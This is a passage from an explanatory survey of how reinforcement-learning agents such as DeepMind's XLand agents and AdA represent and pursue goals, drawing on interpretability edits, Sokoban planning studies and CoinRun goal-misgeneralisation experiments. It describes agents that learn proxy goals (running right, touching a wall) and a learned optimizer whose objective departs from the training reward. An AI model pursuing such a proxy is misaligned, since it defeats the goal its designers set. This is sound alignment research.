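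The researchers then fitted a self-organising map, also called a Kohonen network, to each module's activations. The map has 900 points in a grid that fills a disc, and each point has a list of numbers, one for each activation in the module. The fitting program takes a recorded state, finds the point whose list is closest to it, and shifts that list slightly towards the state. The lists of neighbouring points also shift, but less. After 5,000 rounds, similar states belong to the same point or to nearby points. The program uses no information about what was happening in the game.

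Labels come in only afterwards. For a property such as "the agent is holding an object", the researchers calculated the share of each point's states in which the property was true. They then used the map as a classifier, which predicts that a state has the property if the share at its point exceeds a threshold. Their measure of success was balanced accuracy,

$$\text{BAC} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right],$$

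where $TP$ and $TN$ are the correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the incorrect ones. It is the average of the success rates on states with the property and states without it. They chose the threshold that made this figure highest, and counted a property as represented if it reached 80%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 states are rewarding. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A classifier that correctly labels 80 of the rewarding states and 720 of the others has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but only 80 of the 260 states it labels as rewarding are. Reaching the threshold therefore shows that a module carries information about a property, though that information may be very imprecise.

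### What the maps show

The network represents whether the agent is in a rewarding state. The policy never receives the reward, so the network has to compute this by combining what the agent sees with the logic of its goal. Activity near one point on the map was enough to identify rewarding states with a balanced accuracy of over 75%.

The recurrent network represents whether the agent is holding something and whether the episode is in its first half. The goal-encoding module represents neither, but the goal-attention module's output represents both. The goal-encoding module clearly represents the number of options in the goal, which the goal-attention module's output does not. The goal-encoding module also distinguishes between states one predicate away from reward and states several away.

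Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent understands its situation well but attends mainly to the option it is following. The maps represented very well the states that were rewarding and in which the network had correctly predicted every predicate in the satisfied option. No module represented the states in which the network had correctly predicted every predicate in the whole goal, including options the agent might not be pursuing.

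The evidence for that inference is indirect, because the second property is whether all the network's predictions are correct. If the network made only a few scattered errors about the other options, the maps might still fail to separate the states with errors from the rest. A map with 900 points can also miss information that a classifier trained to find it would pick up. A more direct test would compare the network's accuracy on predicates in the current option with its accuracy on those in the other options.

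### Switching to the yellow sphere

In one recorded episode, the agent clearly responded to an option it wasn't pursuing. Its goal had three options, each with a single predicate. One was to have the black pyramid on the orange floor, and another was to have it near the yellow sphere. The pyramid and the floor were in view at the start, but the sphere was behind the agent.

At first, the network's value estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the floor option. The agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, the yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the estimate for the whole goal rose with it. The agent then carried the pyramid to the sphere instead and kept both in view.

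Stooke and colleagues take this as a hint that the agent decides intentionally between options. The estimate changed before the agent reached the sphere, which supports their reading. But the network is built to compare options, so it should switch after such a rise anyway. The agent had to learn that a visible sphere makes the sphere option more promising. That could be a prediction based on the route to the sphere, or just an association between seeing a named object and earning reward soon.

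In recordings from one probe task, the agent's value estimate rose quickly once it had frozen the slab against the raised floor and could see the pyramid beyond it, before it had climbed up. This suggests that the network represented the slab as a way to the pyramid, even if the agent had thrown it there by accident. In the three-cube task, the agent stopped moving the cubes once they were in a rewarding arrangement, but its value estimate and internal activity did not resemble those in other successful episodes. Either the network represented the success only weakly, or something else made the agent stop.

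### Values that agree with one another

The value of a whole goal should be at least as high as the value of its best option. Stooke and colleagues measured how often the agent's own estimates satisfied

$$\hat{v}^{[0]}_t \geq \max_{i>0} \hat{v}^{[i]}_t,$$

where $\hat{v}^{[0]}_t$ is the estimate for the whole goal at timestep $t$ and $\hat{v}^{[i]}_t$ is the estimate for option $i$. They used only goals with two or three options, because the condition holds trivially for a single option. On average, it held in about 90% of the frames in an episode.

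This measures whether the estimates agree with one another, not whether they are accurate. An agent that assigned every goal and option a value of 100 would score 100%. An agent with accurate estimates could fail, because the inequality is guaranteed to hold only for perfect play. Suppose an agent earns 300 when its only option is to put the pyramid on the floor, but 250 when it also has a sphere option, because it wastes time going back and forth. Accurate estimates of its performance would then violate the inequality.

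### What training put there

Some of these representations are less surprising given how the agent was trained. The network was trained on the simulator's answers to predict predicates, and only a little logic is needed to get from those predictions to whether the agent is in a rewarding state. The training penalties described earlier also pushed the estimate for the whole goal towards that of the best option, so the designers partly trained for value consistency directly.

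The reward also influenced these estimates through a further penalty on the difference between the agent's internal value estimate and that of the training-only component, which does receive the reward. The agent therefore had a lot of help in learning to judge its success from what it sees.

Networks can develop representations of this kind without such labels. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The training data did not mark the subgoals, but simple classifiers could identify the current one from the network's activations, with accuracy that rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Researchers could find out how much XLand's agents would learn unaided by training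 one without the predicate predictor and analysing its activations in the same way.

All three accounts of a successful agent allow for a representation of reward. An agent pursuing the given goal needs to detect when it has achieved that goal. An agent that habitually moves things around until it succeeds needs to detect when to stop. Even an agent with a fixed goal of its own would probably represent reward, because training favors accurate estimates of future return, and those depend on whether the agent is being rewarded now.

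The larger limitation is that information can be present in a network without affecting what the agent does. To show that the information affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent then behaves as predicted. Stooke and colleagues report no such edits in their analysis, but other researchers have made them in simpler agents.

### Moving a maze agent's target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in generated mazes. The cheese was always in or near the top-right corner during training, and in new mazes the agent sometimes heads for that corner instead of the cheese.

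About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, known as channels. The researchers inspected them and found 11 whose activity followed the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze, and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. This action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

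The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647, the agent has a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong step. Moving the cheese redirected the agent better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

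This network at least partly separates where to go from how to get there, since it uses the same navigation skill for whatever target the researchers insert. That is more like pursuing a goal than following a fixed route. But which target the agent pursues depends on cues. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for path length. An agent that wanted the cheese and considered the length of the journey would have little reason to respond to straight-line distance, which ignores walls. The pattern looks more like capable navigation combined with a heuristic triggered by seeing cheese nearby.

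Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers calculated the difference that cheese makes to the network's activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The network therefore doesn't seem to have a simple variable that sets how strongly the agent pursues cheese.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Research on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, has found something closer to planning. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent trained for 250 million steps on generated levels with four boxes. The agent had no built-in planner, but its network processed each observation three times before choosing an action, and its memory was laid out as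 a grid matching the board.

Small classifiers called linear probes were trained to predict, from the network's activations for each square, whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the agent's raw observation of the board. Together, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing, as one would expect if it were refining a plan.

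To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

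| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied widely between sets of random weights, but the probe edits did much better in every layer. The agent also completed the level after changing course, so the edits did more than disrupt its next move.

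Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another agent with the same type of network. They labelled 59 of its 96 memory channels "path channels", which show the directions in which the agent or a box will move from each square. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

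The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and remove it, so that another path can replace it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers also compared editing the channels with editing through probes. Across 10,000 moves, editing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, and editing through a probe did so 82.5% of the time. For the channels that track the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also use channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well even if it partly uses activity that doesn't cause that behaviour.

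Taufeeque and colleagues regard their agent as a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, a network that searches internally for actions that serve an objective. They also found a small difference between that objective and the training reward. Training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step, which favours short routes, but the strength of a path in the network does not reflect its length. In ordinary play, the agent usually takes short routes because its search connects a box to a target sooner along them. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

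These results make it more plausible that XLand's agents could have learned to plan, but the conditions were very different. The Sokoban agents see the whole board, while XLand's agents see small first-person images. The Sokoban agents also have extra computation for each move, and their mistakes can be permanent, whereas XLand's generated worlds contain no inescapable pits. Sokoban's objective never changes, so these experiments don't test whether a network would apply its planning to whatever goal it receives. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

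### When decoding gives little control

Editing does not always work so well. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had to collect a key and reach a goal in a grid world. From the model's activations shortly before an answer, they could predict fairly well how settled its choice of action was. But adding a pattern associated with a different action to the activations produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random pattern of equal size. Replacing the activations for all of the last 12 or so words and word fragments of the model's reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

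Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice switched its preferred action in every case where its confidence in the action it would eventually take was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that confidence was at least 95%. Okcu and colleagues caution that their failed edits do not show that the model ignores the information in its activations. The two tests had slightly different targets, since the decoding measured how settled the choice was and the edits had to change which action the model chose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast and suggests that the information is spread over many layers, so editing one has little effect.

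Researchers can also edit the scene instead of the network. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using an agent trained in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with a newly generated map in each episode. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe while keeping everything else the same. In 95.61% of cases, the agent's value estimate was highest when both were present, so the agent had learned more than to value the sight of a diamond.

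The same estimate relied on a shortcut. The agent earns most rewards only once per episode and has no memory, so it can't recall which ones it has collected. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late scenes, and in 89.1% of pairs the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes. The network apparently uses a full inventory as a sign that little reward remains. A single network can thus combine a fairly exact rule with a rough heuristic. However, these tests concern the value estimate, which in a standard agent of this kind guides training but does not choose the actions.

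### The missing experiment in XLand

No published study appears to edit the internal activations of an agent trained in XLand or a similarly broad space of tasks. The closest work decodes information from such agents' activations without changing them. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, splits an agent's activations into features and compares these with concepts such as the shape the agent selects or the rule it seems to follow.

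XLand-MiniGrid, a smaller environment that generates grid-world tasks in the style of XLand, would be a practical place to start. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program can compute the exact sequence of subgoals that solves each task. Researchers could use these sequences to label the agent's activations. But the agents there never receive a description of their goal, so an experiment on following instructions would have to add one.

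In XLand, it would be useful to edit the network so that it represents a rewarding state while the agent is still searching. If the agent then stopped and stayed where it was, that would show that this representation controls when the agent stops experimenting. It would not show whether the agent plans or only tries things until the representation appears.

The predicate predictor could help distinguish a wrong goal from a misunderstood instruction. Suppose an agent is told "do not hold the purple sphere" and keeps holding it. If the network wrongly predicts that the goal is satisfied, the agent may be trying to follow an instruction it has misread. If the network correctly predicts that the goal is not satisfied, and the agent keeps holding the sphere even though it can easily put objects down in other tasks, a habit or a proxy goal is more likely.

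## AdA: adapting to hidden rules over repeated attempts

The 2021 agents had one attempt at each task and could not see their reward. AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), gets several attempts at the same task and sees its rewards as it earns them. This gives it a chance to notice when a habit doesn't work in a particular game and try something else.

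Like the earlier agents, AdA receives a description of its goal. But it may have to discover how its world works, because in its version of XLand, objects can turn into other objects under rules that vary from game to game.

### Objects that turn into other objects

The extended playground, XLand 2.0, adds production rules to its games. Each rule has a condition, which is a single predicate, and a list of objects to create. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the listed objects appear. For example, a rule might have the condition near(yellow sphere, black cube) and create a purple cube and a black cube. If the agent carries the sphere to the black cube, it in effect turns the sphere into a purple cube, since a new black cube replaces the old one. A rule with an empty list simply destroys the objects in its condition.

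The goals became simpler. Each is a single predicate or its negation, with no AND or OR, and none mentions floors. But with production rules, a simple goal can require a series of steps, which the 2021 goals could not. To hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet, an agent may have to make a purple pyramid and then take it to a yellow sphere.

The agent receives a table of the rules, but the task generator can hide parts of it. It can hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that the rule exists. It can also hide one object everywhere in the table, or hide the relation in a condition. If the relation is hidden, the agent knows which two objects matter but not whether they must touch, be near each other or be in sight of each other.

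To build a task, the generator draws a goal at random and adds between one and four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to get the objects it needs. It then adds up to ten distractor objects and dead-end rules that use up objects and create only distractors. Triggering a dead-end rule can put the goal out of reach until the next attempt. AdA, unlike the 2021 agents, therefore trained on tasks where it could not undo some mistakes within an attempt.

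### Several attempts and one memory

Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds (75 to 300 timesteps). The world then returns to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces. In training, an episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task. AdA keeps its memory across trials and loses it only when a new episode begins.

This setup is called memory-based meta-reinforcement learning. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward over the whole episode, so discovering in the first trial which objects combine can help the agent earn more reward in later trials. Training therefore favours networks that remember and use such discoveries, and in theory it pushes them towards Bayes-optimal behaviour.

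At every timestep, AdA's network combines the camera image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, the previous action, the previous reward and the time and trials remaining into one list of numbers. These lists go to a Transformer-XL, a type of transformer designed for long sequences. It can look back over about 1,800 timesteps, enough for six trials of the maximum length. Agents with an ordinary recurrent network as their memory failed to adapt, but adding attention over past states to that network recovered most of the transformer's performance.

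The learning algorithm, Muesli, also trains the network to predict rewards, values and its own actions up to four timesteps ahead. That is about half a second of play, far too short for a plan that combines several objects. Any longer plan would have to form inside the transformer, just as Sokoban agents learned to plan without a built-in planner.

AdA always receives its goal as part of its input. If the goal is "hold the black cube", AdA may have to find out how to make one, but it never has to infer the goal from its rewards. Past rewards confirm whether it has succeeded. AdA's trials therefore test how well it learns about its world, and they test its understanding of instructions only to the extent that the instruction still matters once rewards start to arrive.

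### Choosing tasks by estimated regret

The team's main auto-curriculum, or method of choosing tasks to suit AdA's current ability, is prioritised level replay. It keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's estimated regret is high. One time in five, it trains AdA on a task from the archive. Otherwise, it has AdA play a new task from the pool without training on it. If the estimated regret on the new task is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task replaces the one with the lowest. Estimates go out of date as AdA improves, so the method also gives some priority to tasks it has not replayed recently.

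The program can't calculate regret directly, so it uses the errors in AdA's own predictions instead. If $\hat{v}_t$ is the return AdA expects at timestep $t$, the error is

$$\left| r_t + \gamma \hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t \right|.$$

Suppose AdA estimates a return of 20, then raises its estimate to 60 when a black cube appears. With no reward at that moment and a discount factor of 0.99, the error is $0.99 \times 60 - 20 = 39.4$. The program averages the errors over the last trial only, because large errors in earlier trials are a normal part of exploring.

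Prediction error can be a poor estimate of regret. If AdA never finds out how to make the cube and expects to earn nothing, its error is zero, even if a better player would have earned 100. An agent that pursues the wrong goal and correctly predicts its low reward also has a small error. Only controlled experiments can settle whether regret-based curricula can nevertheless prevent proxy goals.

The team also revised the task filter from 2021 and used the new version in most of its scaling experiments. Unlike the old filter, the new one can admit goals such as "do not hold the purple sphere". It compares AdA with a policy that does nothing. A task can qualify if AdA does clearly worse than that policy in at least three of ten episodes, provided AdA's scores vary enough and it doesn't already do well in most episodes. AdA can therefore train on some tasks where it keeps spoiling a goal that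 was satisfied from the start, and these could correct an agent that grabs whatever its goal mentions.

Both methods did much better than drawing tasks at random, and prioritised level replay did best, particularly when the agent had many trials.

### Wrong Pair Disappears

Wrong Pair Disappears, one of the team's hand-built probe tasks, is a good example of how AdA uses its trials. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world does not contain one at first. Two rules are fully hidden from the agent. One creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. The agent can go down drops in the terrain but not back up, and it can see only a small part of the world at a time.

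Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C. Bringing A to B creates the cube, bringing A to C destroys both, and bringing B to C does nothing. In the first trial, AdA can't know which pair to try. If it brings A to B, the cube appears, and AdA can pick it up and earn reward for the rest of the trial. If it brings A to C first, it can't earn any reward until the world resets.

In the second trial, all three objects are back in place. An agent that remembers the first trial can repeat a combination that worked or avoid one that led to a dead end. The team found that when AdA is given only one or two trials, it tries different combinations and reaches either the solution or a dead end. Once it finds the solution, it uses later trials to pick up the right objects faster and with fewer detours. When given eight trials, more than it ever had in training, AdA earns a reward in the last trial close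 to that of a copy fine-tuned on the probe tasks.

An agent that tried the three pairs in random order and remembered nothing would have a 50% chance of finding the right pair before the fatal one, in the eighth trial as in the first. An agent that remembered the outcomes could succeed in every trial from the second onward, if it had enough time. AdA's improvement therefore depends on what it learned in earlier trials. The team calls its behaviour "hypothesis-driven", but the recordings would look much the same if AdA simply avoided repeating what had gone wrong.

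### Test tasks and human players

The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks, whose games had not appeared in training, and on 30 single-agent probe tasks. This version had trained for 100 billion timesteps. Training took five weeks, including one week to train a smaller teacher network that AdA imitated at the start. To compare results across tasks, the team divided AdA's reward in the last trial by the best reward that a fine-tuned copy achieved.

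In its first trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt did not reduce its zero-shot performance. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of the test tasks. The largest gain came between one and two trials, and smaller gains continued up to 13. Another version, trained with a longer memory and up to 24 trials per episode, kept improving in episodes of more than half an hour. A version trained partly on cooperative two-player tasks improved on almost 90% of its own test tasks.

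For comparison, 100 people played the 30 probe tasks after practising on 23 other tasks. People can't clear their memory between episodes, so each person played each task for only one episode, with a set number of trials. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs.

The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about who plays better. The team therefore also divided each group's scores by that group's own best. This makes the learning curves easier to compare but removes any difference in final skill. For example, if people improved from 0.3 to 0.6 and AdA from 0.4 to 0.8, both curves would run from 50% to 100%. The results support little more than the claim that AdA adapts within roughly as many attempts as people need.

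AdA could solve a version of the Small Workstation task in which all the rules were visible, but people could not, probably because it requires very precise handling of objects. People did solve Spacer Tool, where the player has to push two objects together with a third because lifting or touching them would destroy them. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks, and AdA did not discover the method even with repeated attempts and visible rewards.

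### Learning from a demonstration

AdA may struggle with Spacer Tool because it never discovers that it can push one object with another, or because it can't carry out that method. To test how much AdA could learn from a demonstration, the team let a fine-tuned copy control the avatar during the first trial while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then played the remaining trials. Although it had never trained with demonstrations of this kind, its median score on the probe tasks was higher with a demonstration than without one for every number of trials tested, but it still fell short of the demonstration.

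Demonstrations helped most with short routes and with tasks that needed one or two production rules. When a solution involved three or more rules, AdA often remembered only some of them and went back to experimenting. One task required it to destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, and it did not seem to remember the destruction step. AdA also struggled with long routes, probably because the demonstration no longer fitted in its memory.

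The team also recorded human experts on six tasks. AdA did better than its human demonstrator on two of them, but it still failed at Spacer Tool, as did the fine-tuned copy. Overlooking the solution therefore does not fully explain AdA's failure there, and the failure is weak evidence about AdA's goal.

### More tasks and larger networks

To test the effect of task diversity, the team trained agents on two pools of tasks made by the same generator. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, giving 200 million tasks. The larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, giving 25 billion tasks. The team trained networks of 76 million and 175 million parameters on each pool for 25 billion timesteps.

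Both networks scored higher on test tasks when trained on the larger pool, especially on tasks that were hard for them, and the larger network gained more. The team suggests that large networks are more prone to overfitting when the pool is small, meaning that they rely on details of the training tasks that don't carry over to new ones.

A rough calculation suggests that the benefit probably came more from the number of different games and worlds than from the billions of ways to combine them. In these experiments, the program ran each accepted task for 30 episodes. If the numbers of trials and their lengths were spread evenly over their ranges, that is about 20,000 timesteps per task, so 25 billion timesteps were enough for only about 1.3 million tasks. The agents would have trained on fewer than 1% of the tasks even in the smaller pool, but they met the same games and worlds repeatedly.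 Each game would have come up about 25 times with the smaller pool and two or three times with the larger one.

A second experiment supports this. The team replaced the 4,000 worlds with a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects, and kept the number of games the same. Making the network larger eventually lowered scores in the empty room but kept raising them in the varied terrain. The agents had different teachers in the two conditions, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference.

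The larger pool adds no new kind of task in which following a habit and pursuing the described goal would lead to different actions, so the higher scores are not evidence that more varied training makes an agent more likely to pursue that goal.

### Open versions, with and without a stated goal

DeepMind has not released XLand, and few research groups could afford to train an agent like AdA. Most later work uses smaller, open environments, which differ in whether the agent is told its goal. An agent that isn't told has to infer its goal from its rewards. If it then pursues something else, it may have had too little information to identify the intended goal, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would treat a goal it had been given.

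*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt XLand's goals and production rules in a two-dimensional grid that runs at millions of steps per second. In the main experiments, agents were shown neither the rules nor the goal. They had 25 trials at each test task and still did badly on many tasks, even after one trillion steps of training on the most varied set. When the researchers left some types of goal out of training, agents did much worse on those types. They had to recognise from reward alone a kind of goal they had never pursued, which AdA never had to do.

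The same researchers ran a small experiment in which they gave the agent its goal and the rules. They trained it on 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It could solve simple tasks, but not optimally, and its 20th-percentile score was close to zero. So a stated goal is not enough to make new tasks easy, at least for a simple agent with this amount of training.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) built XLand-100B, a dataset that records how agents learn in this environment. They first trained an agent that could see its goal and rules. They then hid both and trained the agent further on about 30,000 individual tasks, recording its progress over more than 100 billion steps. If the goal and rules had stayed visible, the agent would have solved new tasks straight away, leaving little learning to record.

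They used the recordings to train transformers with Algorithm Distillation, which teaches a network to predict the next action in another agent's learning history. The histories show agents improving, so a network that continues the pattern should improve too. On 1,024 new tasks from the simplest set, where the goal was again hidden, average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The method struggled on harder tasks, even ones from its training data. A related method, which predicts an expert's action from past experience, failed on even the simplest tasks, probably because the agent sees only part of the grid.

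That second method has since worked better elsewhere. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a modified version on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robotics, driving and building control. The model has to infer each task from past observations, actions and rewards, with no description of the goal. Given expert demonstrations of new tasks, it matched or exceeded the experts in two domains and fell short of them by no more than about a quarter in two more.

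The vector that represents the goal is easier to inspect in the system from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Its agents are not told their goal and have to find the most rewarding cell in a grid within a few episodes. Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning generalised well only after training on both many layouts and many reward functions. AdA's larger task pool had more worlds and more games, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

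Grigsby and colleagues combined this kind of training with a policy that takes as input a vector $z$ summarising what is rewarding. The agent can estimate $z$ by finding the value for which $\phi(s)^\top z$ best matches the rewards it has seen, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of learned features of state $s$. The combined system performed as well as meta-reinforcement learning on familiar reward functions and generalised to some outside the training set. In principle, researchers could replace $z$ and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, which is much harder with a goal mixed into AdA's memory.

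Kinetix differs because its goal never changes. For *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks. In each one, the agent uses whatever motors and thrusters the level contains to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Because the agent learns this goal in training, it doesn't need to read a description of the goal or infer it during a test. It can also see everything in the level, so it needs no memory.

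After training, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed levels at the first attempt, some of the medium ones and few of the large ones. Prioritised level replay had helped AdA, but in preliminary experiments in this environment it did no better than random sampling. The researchers instead chose levels by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score is highest at a 50% success rate and zero for levels the agent always solves or always fails.

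Matthews and colleagues also placed the blue shape out of reach at the top of the level and checked whether the agent moved underneath it. The agent did this well with a car-like machine and a thruster-driven one, less well with a snake-like one, and only weakly with randomly built machines. But training had also given it a small reward whenever the green and blue shapes got closer together, so the test can't show whether the agent had the goal of making them touch or just a habit of moving them closer.

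A level called Car-Ramp comes closer to separating them, because the car must first back away from the target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. The general agent managed this about 5% of the time without having seen the level, while an agent trained on that level alone for a billion timesteps never did. A simple habit of moving closer can't explain those successes, but the agent could still have such a habit, since it failed about 95% of the time. Ignoring discounting, backing away doesn't reduce the total extra reward, which is a multiple of the starting distance minus the final distance.

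Later projects have mostly used these environments to measure ability. *ARM-FM* (2025) tests agents on 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks with hidden rules. *DeepPHY* (2025) uses Kinetix, with the same fixed objective, to test the physical reasoning of models that process images and text. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) studies delays in robot control using 12 Kinetix tasks with no language input.

### Pursuing a goal or searching by habit

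AdA's exploration is more than a fixed routine, because what it does in one trial depends on what happened in earlier trials. The simplest habit that could explain this is to repeat a sequence of actions with fewer detours if it led to reward, and to try another combination if it didn't. Once AdA has earned its first reward, this habit works even if AdA ignores the goal description.

The description could matter more before the first reward, when AdA has no other information about which object to hold. But in Wrong Pair Disappears, an agent that picks up whatever a production rule has just created will end up holding the black cube without having looked for it. AdA's good first-trial scores across many different goals make it very unlikely that it ignores the description, but they don't show that it chooses experiments based on whether they could lead to the described goal.

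The team also checked whether AdA explores more when it has more time. They compared its first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes and found them almost identical. An agent that planned its exploration might give up some early reward to learn things it could use later. But that may rarely be worthwhile in XLand 2.0, and AdA's training gave it little incentive to do so, because rewards from every trial counted and later ones were discounted.

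Agents can improve over repeated attempts without being trained on reward. Algorithm Distillation trains a network only to predict actions, yet the network improves as it plays. It may have learned to pursue goals by imitating agents that did, or it may have learned only how they search. Default actions learned in training can also help an agent where it has no relevant experience. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer trained on many environments outperformed standard learning methods even from a starting state missing from its recorded experience, probably because it had learned which actions tend to be useful.

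AdA's exploration is therefore strong evidence that it has learned to search effectively, but much weaker evidence that it pursues the goal in its description. To test whether it pursues that goal, a tester could let AdA discover one rule that makes a black cube and another that makes a yellow sphere, while rewarding it only for holding the cube. The tester would then change the goal to holding the sphere. An agent that used its knowledge of the rules to pursue the new goal would make the sphere straight away, while one that repeated whatever had earned reward would make another cube. This would be a harder test for AdA than the change of goal was for the 2021 agents, because AdA's memory receives the goal along with its other inputs and could retain the old goal.

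The closest existing evidence comes from a pair of probe tasks with the same layout. In one, the goal is a yellow cube along a path to the right; in the other, it is a black cube along a path to the left. AdA can see the target from the start but loses sight of it before reaching the fork. With only a few trials, it does worse when the target is yellow, because it tends to go to the black cube. It may prefer black cubes or paths to the left, and may fall back on that preference only when it has forgotten where the target was. After a single demonstration, it goes to the yellow cube in the next trial. The goal description was the same throughout, so in this case experience corrected a habit that the description had not.

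## Controlled experiments that separate the intended goal from a proxy

DeepMind did not train XLand's agents or AdA with a particular proxy goal in mind, so its tests could not check whether the agents had learned one. Other researchers have designed experiments to check this. They generate training levels that vary in many ways but rarely separate the intended goal from a proxy, then test the agent on levels where the two conflict.

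The agents in these experiments receive no description of a goal, and each has one intended goal throughout training, so the results apply to goal-conditioned agents only by analogy. The results still show what kind of variety corrects a proxy goal and how much of it an agent needs.

### The coin that never moved

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues kept the coin beside the wall at the right end of every training level, then moved it to random places for the test. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

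The agent could have been running to the right or heading for the wall. To find out, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The same training run had therefore produced two different proxies, moving right in the agent's behaviour and touching the wall in its value estimates. This is a reason for caution about XLand, where Stooke and colleagues treated changes in value estimates as a hint of what an agent intended. However, XLand's network also uses such estimates to choose between options.

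Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with V-MPO, the algorithm that trained the 2021 XLand agents, and drew training levels from a set of about 100 million. The agent still learned to run to the end of the level. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it was probably collecting only the coins it happened to run into.

A shortage of levels can't explain this result. Langosco and colleagues say that the variety in Procgen's levels is insufficient by itself and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". When they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the last fifth of every training level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

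### Mazes, keys and chests

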